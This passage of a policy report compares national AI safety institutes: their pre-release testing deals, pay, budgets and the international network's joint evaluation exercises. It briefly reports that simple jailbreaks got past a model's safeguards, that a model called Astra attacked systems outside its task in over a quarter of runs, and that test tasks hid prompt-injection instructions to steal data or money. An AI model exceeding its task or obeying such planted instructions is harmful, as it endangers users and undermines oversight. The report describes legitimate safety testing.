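*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". No law limits it, and companies cannot read its rules. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that one president can decide in secret who gets a powerful model and when. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, instead argues from the same events that the voluntary approach has failed,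 that the country needs the kind of regulatory body the order avoided, and that unpredictable interruptions drive customers towards Chinese models.

One export ban and one request do not yet amount to a system. But OpenAI changed its launch two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which probably influenced the decision. The US institute's lack of power to delay a release therefore matters less than it did in 2024, because the US government has shown that it can stop a model by other means. A company that refuses a test has to take that into account. The UK institute has no such backing when it deals with an American developer.

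### The November bill

Two members of the House of Representatives, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make the voluntary review mandatory. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that it would give the NSA full access to the most powerful models to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

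According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations for the review. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change, along with information about its training, the company's own safety tests and the plans for deployment. The NSA would have 30 days and could extend the period once by another 30. A company could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

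| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Access before release | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British agreements | UK institute | Voluntary, on terms agreed with each developer | The developer decides |
| American agreements | US institute, with experts from other agencies | Voluntary, on terms agreed with each developer | The developer decides |
| Order of June 2026 | Federal government, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The developer decides, since the order creates no licence |
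| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Mandatory, 30 days with a possible 30 more | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations |

The bill addresses all three weaknesses of voluntary testing: late access, restricted access and the lack of any power to delay a release. It also creates a new weakness, because an understaffed agency would let models through by being slow. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but the government would also need enough capacity to do them. The bill has gone to two House committees and is a long way from becoming law. If it passed, an intelligence agency would carry out mandatory pre-release testing in the United States, which would be further from the British model than anything the US government has done so far.

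### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

None of these four institutes has a pre-release test on record. They differ in what other testing they do and in how much pre-release access matters to their work.

In March 2026 Japan's institute was still planning the environment it would use to evaluate frontier models independently. It could not have made much use of an unreleased model before then, even if a developer had offered one.

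Singapore's best-known test was the red-teaming challenge on languages and cultures in November 2024. Participants attacked Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, which were all already available to the public. Early access hardly matters for this kind of test, because a bias in Malay or Tamil is just as easy to find after release, and a company can usually correct it then.

South Korea's law does not clearly authorise its institute to evaluate AI systems, even those already released. The South Korean and Canadian institutes have taken part in the network's joint exercises, but this is not the same as having an agreement with a developer.

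Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea could all start by testing models developed in their own countries, a task the Bletchley summit gave each government. No foreign government could easily prevent this. Canada has Cohere, South Korea has Naver and LG, and companies and public laboratories in Japan and Singapore also train language models. Most of these models are less capable than the leading ones, so testers would learn less about the most serious dangers. They would still gain practice and a record to show to OpenAI or Anthropic.

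The institutes that copied the British name differ in how much capacity they went on to build. Canada's looks weakest, because evaluations were the one thing it was supposed to do. Japan and Singapore gave their institutes other work, and both institutes have done a good deal of it, so they serve a purpose even though they lack a central part of the British design.

### Are the testers too dependent on the companies?

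An institute that needs a company's consent for each test has a reason to be lenient in its reports on that company. It might leave out an embarrassing result, soften the wording or accept a short deadline without complaint. Its staff could do all this without any dishonesty, because they value a good working relationship with the company.

The staff also tend to come from the industry, as several of Hogarth's early recruits did. The US institute has an additional conflict of interest because it tests the companies' products and also serves as "industry's primary point of contact" within the federal government, in NIST's words. A body with both roles may prefer helping the industry to examining it.

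The American government has acted on such a concern once. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director of the US institute after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reports, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, and the reported worry did not extend to OpenAI. The case did little to settle the concern, because it looks more like a political quarrel than the application of a rule about conflicts of interest.

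The British reply is that trust makes the tests possible. De Zoete told the parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This reply addresses the institute's access to models but not its impartiality, which a critic would say the trusted relationships undermine.

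The published results are a better defence, because some of them are unflattering to the companies. The institutes reported that simple jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards, and the UK institute reported that Astra attacked systems outside its task in more than a quarter of runs. Anthropic still had an agreement with the UK institute more than a year after the report on its safeguards, so the institute did not lose its access by publishing it. Anthropic did withhold a model in September 2026, reportedly because the US government asked it to. But outsiders see only what the institutes choose to publish, so they can't know whether the institutes held back worse results.

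If testing were mandatory, the tester would no longer need to please the companies, but politicians might then pressure it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's say over trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Such abuse would be harder to detect in an NSA review, since much of the work would be classified. The UK institute has less power to abuse, and it publishes at least some of its results.

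A British law would not fully solve the problem either. Parliament could require developers to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain, so the institute would no longer depend on their goodwill. But if Washington again asked American companies to withhold their models, they would have to choose between the two governments, and might launch in Britain later or not at all.

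## Did other governments copy the way the UK recruits and pays?

The US institute recruited much the same kind of people as the British one, but none of the five later institutes has come close to the UK's staff or budget. In December 2025, Japan's prime minister ordered an expansion of the Japanese institute to 200 people and named Britain as the standard to match.

### What the UK institute pays

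Britain's institute pays its technical staff more than civil-service pay scales allow, without changing the scales. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary government salary, and the allowance can be larger than the salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a post at the institute, lists five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
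| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

These posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs. The employer pays a 28.97 percent pension contribution on the base salary only, so the allowance costs the state less than an equal rise in salary would.

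The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research institute for AI and data science, offered between £45,505 and £58,482 for research posts in August. Even the lowest level in the table pays more. But even with the allowance, the AI Safety Institute pays less than the AI companies, so it also has to offer something else. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes Xander Davies, an American who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. At 25 he leads its red team, and few employers give that much responsibility to someone his age.

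### Outsiders and civil servants

The scientists and Hogarth came from outside the civil service, but career officials have helped to run the institute from the start. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister and worked on Brexit and the response to COVID-19, according to his government profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

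Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, fits the image of a start-up better. His company, Look After My Bills, went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme for new technology firms, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). But he also knew government well, having helped to set up the institute. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reports that he advised an education secretary from 2010 to 2013. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, is a civil servant who led the original taskforce's work on safety, according to the profile *Nate Burnikell*.

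The British design paired researchers with people who knew how to get funding and decisions from ministries. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, does some of both kinds of work. She is the institute's chief technology officer and has also advised the prime minister on AI since August 2025.

The US institute hired a similar mix of people. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser to President Biden. According to *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024), Paul Christiano joined as head of AI safety in April 2024, along with Adam Russell, an AI research director from the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich, a political scientist from Stanford. The acting chief operating officer came from another federal agency.

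Christiano had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, which suggests shared experts helped spread the design. But it doesn't show that the US government copied a British hiring method, because any government looking for an AI safety specialist in 2024 had few people to choose from.

The Americans also made their first technical appointments quickly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, counts 74 days from the appointment of the US institute's leadership to Christiano's. Britain's taskforce had hired research leads by the time of its first progress report, 81 days after Hogarth's appointment. But Christiano's appointment came five and a half months after Raimondo's announcement at Bletchley.

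### Staff and budgets compared

By May 2024 the British institute's technical team had more than 30 people. The most detailed later figures come from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute. It says the British institute had more than 200 staff in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists, with a target of 300. It mentions university professors and former Google and OpenAI employees among the recruits.

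The Indian Express gave a lower figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which probably covers only technical staff. The personal website veda.ng reported in August that the institute's homepage listed more than 100 technical staff, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's September notice *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. These figures don't separate permanent employees from secondees, who work at the institute while another employer keeps their job open. They probably also exclude outside researchers on grants, for which UK AISI offered up to £200,000 in October 2024.

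Many British budget figures cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions a £240 million grant in 2025 but puts the annual budget at about £66 million ($89 million). The Indian Express reports £360 million, which is also a total, so neither that figure nor the 2025 grant is comparable to one year of American funding.

Annual comparisons of the US and UK institutes' budgets seem to disagree. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that the UK institute had almost six times as much money as the American one. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference comes from a federal technology fund's loan of $10 million over two years, which raises the US institute's 2026 total from the $10 million Congress gives it each year to about $15 million.

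The table gives the latest figures for each institute. The conversions use rates of $1.34 to the pound and 150 yen, 1,400 won, 1.27 Singapore dollars and 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar.

| Institute | Staff | Funding | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists (September 2025) | £66 million a year (September 2026) | $89 million a year |
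| United States | About 30, with a target of 80 (2024) | $10 million a year, plus the loan (2026) | $15 million in 2026 |
| Japan | 31, including people with a second post elsewhere (April 2026) | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, in the supplementary budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 million, then $59 million |
| South Korea | At least 30 planned (2024) | 10 to 20 billion won a year planned (2024) | $7–14 million a year |
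| Singapore | Unclear | S$10 million a year (2024) | $8 million a year |
| Canada | Unclear | C$50 million over five years (2024) | $7 million a year |

The Korean and Canadian amounts are plans from 2024, and actual spending may differ. Singapore's S$10 million a year over five years equals the S$50 million set-up grant that Centre for Future Generations dates to 2022. If this is the same money, Singapore committed it before any AI safety institute existed, so the figure can't show how much the government was willing to spend on following Britain.

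LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a British government spokesperson calling the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind in the world, and the table supports the claim that it is the best-funded. Its funding lead is likely to grow, because in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At $10 million a year, Congress would take about 16 years to give the US institute that much.

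High salaries explain only a small part of the gap. Paying a hundred people at the top British level would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. The rest pays for other staff, computing and outside research. All of Canada's $7 million a year would cover about 36 such salaries. A small institute could afford a dozen good testers at British rates, but it would have much less money for the computing they need.

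### What stands in the way

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people able to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted talented people to come to the US institute for "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more money. Short stays suit researchers who don't want a government career, but testers may expect to work soon for a company whose model they are testing. This is awkward for an institute that outsiders already suspect of being too close to the industry.

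Funding has been slow to arrive. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to establish the US institute in law, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, but his bill provides $20 million. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented lawmakers from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

Security clearance limits recruitment in Britain. One of the institute's advertisements on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, requires a clearance that takes at least two years of UK residence, and willingness to undergo stricter vetting later. According to another on the same site, *Research Scientist*, for work on chemical and biological risks, the stricter vetting is largely open only to British nationals. The institute therefore can't simply hire the best person from a laboratory in California for tests that depend on state secrets. A smaller country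 with a similar rule would have even fewer candidates.

Distance from the laboratories also matters. Google DeepMind is in London, and in May 2024 the UK institute announced that it would open a San Francisco office to be near many of the other companies. Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore have far fewer people who have worked on a frontier model. But the US institute has a fraction of the British budget even though most of the leading developers are in the US, so location can't be the main reason it is small.

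The choice of host probably matters more than distance. Singapore's institute belongs to a university and South Korea's to a public research organisation, and each presumably hires much as its host does. The Turing Institute's salaries suggest that a British institute on a normal research pay scale could not have offered £145,000. Governments that put their institutes in existing organisations saved time and administrative work but took on those organisations' pay scales.

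Transformer doubts that Washington could simply copy the British model, partly because the two governments work differently. It adds that even a budget as large as the UK institute's might not give the US institute any authority. The UK institute's influence depends partly on who its staff are and whom they advise, and a larger budget doesn't provide such staff or access.

### Japan sets out to match Britain

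Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) described a draft national plan in December 2025 to double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute from about 30 "immediately". On 19 December a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to use the UK institute as the benchmark for the quality and number of staff, starting with an increase to 60. The same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

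Takaichi gave growing public anxiety about AI safety as the reason. The Cabinet Office adds that Japan's institute has far less money and far fewer staff than the British and American ones, and needs more of both if Japan wants to lead in writing international rules. But its own table lists about 30 staff at both the Japanese and American institutes, so the claim about staff is true only of Britain. The party committee wanted AI developers around the world to ask the Japanese institute to evaluate their frontier models before release.

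The committee also recognized that increasing staff numbers would not be enough. It asked the government to let the institute hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, set their salaries flexibly, and pay them more than civil servants earn. This is essentially the British approach, although the committee's text, as the Cabinet Office reproduces it, doesn't mention the allowance that makes the approach work in the UK.

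The Cabinet Office's plan is so far smaller than the order, with 60 people in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 and no date for reaching 200. The institute has been hiring researchers and engineers, but some of the first additions will be officials, as the government also plans to second about 13 people from the ministries for one or two years. Five of them would work on safety guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, three on security, and three on running the organisation. One would handle relations with foreign institutes and one would survey how people use AI. These jobs are useful, but a ministry official on a two-year posting can't replace someone who has trained a frontier model.

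The money arrived faster, with ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 to strengthen the institute, 23 times as much as the year before. It pays for evaluation tools, especially for Japanese-language output, for computing and a test environment, and for robotics research by one of the partner organisations. But a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee funding in later years, and the party committee asked for stable annual funding. In July 2026, three months after Claude Mythos appeared, the cabinet revised its national AI plan. The plan again called for a much stronger institute, this time because of the danger of cyberattacks, as The Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports.

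This is direct evidence that a government used the UK institute as a benchmark, but the figure Takaichi took from Britain, 200, measures the institute's size rather than its results. It appeals to politicians because anyone can check it. The 200 includes the British institute's administrators and policy staff, so Japan could reach that number and still have fewer testers.

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts foreign approaches into three types: Britain and the United States test models themselves, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on their research communities. It wants Japan to combine the strengths of all three. Private companies and public bodies would develop the benchmarks together, and the government would gain the ability to run the tests.

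### Empty shells or a division of labour?

Japan's own government has given the harshest verdict on any of the small institutes. The Cabinet Office writes that Japan's institute has been unable to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and blames a shortage of people and money. It gives two examples of work that others did and the institute released under its own name. A public research institute created a data set for making Japanese-language models safer, which Japan's institute then passed on to other countries. Contractors including the electronics company NEC built a tool, which the institute published, that automatically checks models for harmful output.

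This comes close to copying the form without the function. But the data set and the tool exist, and an office that commissions or collects such things is useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a team of testers. The Cabinet Office evidently thought Japan needed testers too.

There is a good case for leaving the most demanding tests to Britain. A model that can help make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ottawa as in London, and few people in the world can test for that ability. The Centre for Future Generations reports, on anecdotal evidence, that some AI companies chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. If companies prefer strong teams, one strong institute would learn more than six weak ones. Canada has already put resources into a joint effort, the Alignment Project, which it launched with Britain in July 2025. The project is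 a fund of about $20 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

The division of labour fails when the British can't see a model, as happened with Anthropic's in September 2026. Any government that relied on them then knew no more than they did. A government without its own testers also can't judge a British report, because it doesn't know what to ask and can't tell whether a reassuring result comes from a safe model or a rushed test. Smaller institutes could reduce this risk by hiring a few specialists to repeat some of the British tests and adapt others to local languages. Every budget in the table would cover those hires at British salaries.

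The American case is harder to defend as a division of labour. The United States has most of the AI companies, and its government can keep their models from the British. Yet in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several weaknesses and the American one with none, according to Transformer. The US institute hired the right people early and has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but Congress has given it $10 million in each of the past three years.

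## What does the international network pass from one institute to another?

The network mainly passes on ways of testing AI models, including software, translated test questions and rules for grading answers. Its members compared their methods in three joint exercises and changed some of those methods as a result. A government could learn from these exercises how to run a safety institute, but it could not learn whether it needs one, because none of them examined whether an institute's tests had made any model safer.

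### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the European Union agreed to create the network at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. That day, the UK government described the future members as publicly backed institutions "similar to the UK’s AI Safety Institute", so it was already treating its own institute as the standard.

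Several signatories were already working together in pairs. Britain had partnerships with Singapore, the United States and Canada. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the EU's AI Office and the US institute had also agreed in April to develop tools together. The think tank describes the Seoul statement as building on such agreements.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that they discussed AI-generated content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments, and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.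 China had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier but was not invited to join, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. The membership was the same in July 2026.

The table gives an overview of the three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that ran models | Singapore, UK, US | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |
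| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Several, all unnamed |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards, cyberattacks | Data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks by AI agents |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for data leaks and fraud |
| Software | Inspect (UK) and Moonshot (Singapore) | Inspect for the cyber tests | Inspect for the cyber tests, Moonshot for the others |

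The number of members that ran models themselves rose from three to six in eight months. The network may have helped them build this capacity, but some were hiring testers anyway.

### One model, three scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model to see whether they would get the same results. They used Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they didn't need a developer's permission. Their experts met weekly in October and November 2024 to coordinate the work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

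The first test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. The second, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The third, MMMLU, compares a model's abilities in 14 languages. The first two were probably already too easy to tell leading models apart, but this didn't matter because the institutes wanted to learn about their own methods, not about Llama.

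| Institute | Maths problems solved | Reading score (out of 100) | How it prompted the model for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions to reason step by step, no examples |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through the maths problems. Singapore and the United States had even used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. The three teams exchanged their code and records of the model's output, read through the records together, and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning.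 A model that is cut off before it answers gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct until then. After Singapore corrected its score, the gap with the American score almost disappeared.

On the reading test, the Americans spent extra time finding instructions that suited the test, and their score was more than nine points above the British one. Neither score was the result of a mistake. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the tester has not tried very hard, which is the "evaluation-capability gap" that the British science department described in 2023. The institutes discussed the advantages of each method and suggested reporting how a model performs under several of them, rather than choosing a single correct score.

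The three institutes found the maths error because they had not all used the same code. If they had all run Singapore's version, they would all have got about 89.9 percent and had no reason to look for a fault. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it can also lead several institutes to the same wrong figure.

Only the US institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of this gap may have come from the test itself, since the institute gave the model worked examples in English even when the question was in another language. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom a network of ten governments could find more easily than any single institute.

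### Ten languages

The members followed this up in their second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the UK led and the members presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. They translated or checked questions in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, creating about 6,000 new prompts. The questions tested whether two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse requests involving crime or violations of privacy or copyright, and whether jailbreaks could get past their safeguards.

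Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had another AI model grade the answers. Each member then had people grade the answers in the languages it knew. The automated grades looked similar across most languages, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the human graders disagreed with them in several cases, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute without Telugu speakers would have trusted the automated grades and missed the problem.

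The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another about whether an answer was safe, even within one language and with detailed instructions. Some languages had only a few graders, and the graders assessed a single run of the questions. The exercise therefore shows that automated grading is unreliable in some languages, but not precisely how unreliable.

The second part of the exercise dealt with cyberattacks. Britain ran two sets of tasks on Mistral Large, one public and one from France, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Because of the trouble in November, the members agreed on the wording of the prompts before starting, and they used Inspect throughout. They report that this sped up the review of the results, though they don't say by how much.

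In a small but clear case of learning, three institutes saw that their different methods had produced different scores, found out why, and changed the procedure for the next exercise.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, examined AI agents. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest exercise the network had run and credits 70 contributors.

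Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud. The members prepared 156 tasks in English, along with the simulated tools the agents needed, such as a program for sending money, and translated both the tasks and the tools into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but risky. For example, two people in the address book had the same name, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant.

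The larger of the two models behaved as it should in 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23 percent. The failures include dangerous behavior, but also harmless tasks that an agent refused or couldn't complete. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in such a technical failure.

The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even if the material contained a hidden malicious instruction. The team suspects that the models were just worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models were more careful in Farsi.

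Since February, the members had switched from one AI judge to two and begun recording more about the quality of each answer. In response to feedback on the previous exercise, they also kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet so that the verdicts would not influence the graders. The humans still disagreed with the better judge in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and with the other in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreements often arose when an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders usually counted this as a failure because the agent had already begun to help, but some of the AI judges did not.

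The joint exercise gave members a basic method that they could adapt and try to improve. The French team noticed that the instructions asked the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a shorter version without this question and tried it on a model of its own. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception it could not explain.

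The UK institute led the cyber tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They ran two open models on 119 tasks from two public collections, changing one setting at a time. The choice of collection affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) brought almost no further successes, and five attempts at each task gave nearly as reliable a result as ten.

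The tests also contained faults. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, so four out of ten attempts failed. Technical problems such as missing files or broken connections appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but the models were probably somewhat more capable than their scores suggested. The members found these faults by reading the records of what the agents did. Comparing scores would not have revealed them, because every institute used the same faulty task.

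The report on the exercise has errors of its own. Its detailed analysis says that Model E got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, but its summary of findings attributes this to Model F. The Canadian and French teams also give different figures for the larger model's success rate in English, 57 and 60 percent, without explaining why. The members evidently checked the final text less carefully than they had learned to check each other's code.

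### What the members agreed on

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement. The members agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before testing, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Testers should also check the records for technical faults, say how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

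Few testers would disagree with any of this, so reaching agreement was no great achievement, but several of the points reflect problems that the members had met in their own exercises. The members had not settled the harder questions of what testers should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, and how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it. They also disagreed on how flexible the templates for test reports should be, and whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

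The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference. By then some of them had published answers to the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these answers. France advised testers with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Canada wanted testers to publish as much as possible, except for details that would help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks or data on chemical and biological weapons. Singapore explained how to test complete products under realistic conditions.

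The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside testers who assess models for businesses and governments. Two of its recommendations resolve problems from the joint exercises. Testers should always grade different models by the same rules, but they may prompt each model differently to see its best performance, which would have explained the three reading scores of 2024. They should also compare automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers, as the members had done in ten languages.

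The guidance does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. These make up much of what the UK and US institutes do before a model is released. A new institute could use the guidance to run standard tests on a public model, but it would have to learn the most demanding work elsewhere. The network's members planned to cover agents next.

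### A new name and a British coordinator

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would coordinate it. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) had reported both changes the day before. Some later accounts date the new name to February 2026, probably because the British and American institutes published the results of the San Diego meeting that month using the new name.

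The British government attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name also describes the joint exercises quite well, so the members didn't have to abandon much of their joint work. According to their reports, the first two exercises were meant to improve methods, not to find out whether a model was safe, and methods were also the priority in the third.

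Britain's coordinating role gives it influence over the network's agenda but no authority over the other members. In 2026 the UK institute, as coordinator, turned the San Diego meeting's conclusions into written guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US institute founded the network and hosted that meeting, but does not mention the British coordinator. It adds that the US institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that its participation is meant to promote practices that reflect American values.

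Britain coordinates the network, but the members share material from several countries, and the American influence is considerable. The network's guidance builds mainly on a NIST document about automated tests. In a July 2025 exercise, the members also used the US institute's version of a collection of cyber tasks, although no Americans took part.

### Software, words and people

Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, is the clearest example of British work that other institutes have adopted. Testers use it to describe a task, run a model on it and record every step in a standard form, so an institute in Tokyo or Brussels can open a British record and see where an agent went wrong. Institutes that adopt the software also adopt some British ideas about testing, such as what counts as one attempt and what to record.

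The members tried Inspect alongside Singapore's Moonshot in November 2024, and three months later chose Inspect for the cyber tests to avoid further differences in method. This fits the definition of learning better than that of imitation. Singapore used Moonshot for the tests on data leaks and fraud, and the 2026 guidance recommends both tools. Some members may also have used Inspect simply because Britain led the cyber tests, in which case convenience mattered more than their judgement of its quality.

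The members have found it harder to agree on terms. The guidance uses "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can really do, while NIST calls this "performance optimisation". The difference is harmless as long as testers know the terms are equivalent, but it shows that the British and American institutes still write their own manuals.

Much of what the institutes learn probably passes between people and is never written down. The weekly calls of autumn 2024 and the hours spent reading each other's records gave testers a chance to ask how a colleague had solved a problem. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, recommended that it choose work in which cooperation adds something no institute can achieve alone. The tests in many languages meet that condition best. The commentary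 also suggested that members agree on standards for AI companies' own safety plans, but the 2026 guidance deals only with tests.

Agreements between two governments can cover more sensitive matters. Under their agreement of April 2024, the UK and US institutes share information across all their work and have tested unreleased models together. Sharing such results among ten members would be much harder, because a company might not want so many governments to see its unreleased model and each additional member makes a leak more likely. Canada's argument for withholding the most dangerous details shows that the members are aware of the problem. The network has therefore worked with public tests, and the two institutes with the best access to unreleased models can discuss their most important findings outside it.

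Other members, such as Japan and Canada, can learn through the network how to run a cyber test. But they need a separate agreement or an informal conversation with British or American officials to find out what such a test revealed about a new model and what the company did about it.

### Kenya joined before it had an institute

If governments need an institute to join the network, some may have founded one for that reason alone. The requirement is not strict, because Kenya had announced no details of an institute and had not signed the Seoul statement when the American government named it as the final member in September 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They are represented only indirectly, through the EU.

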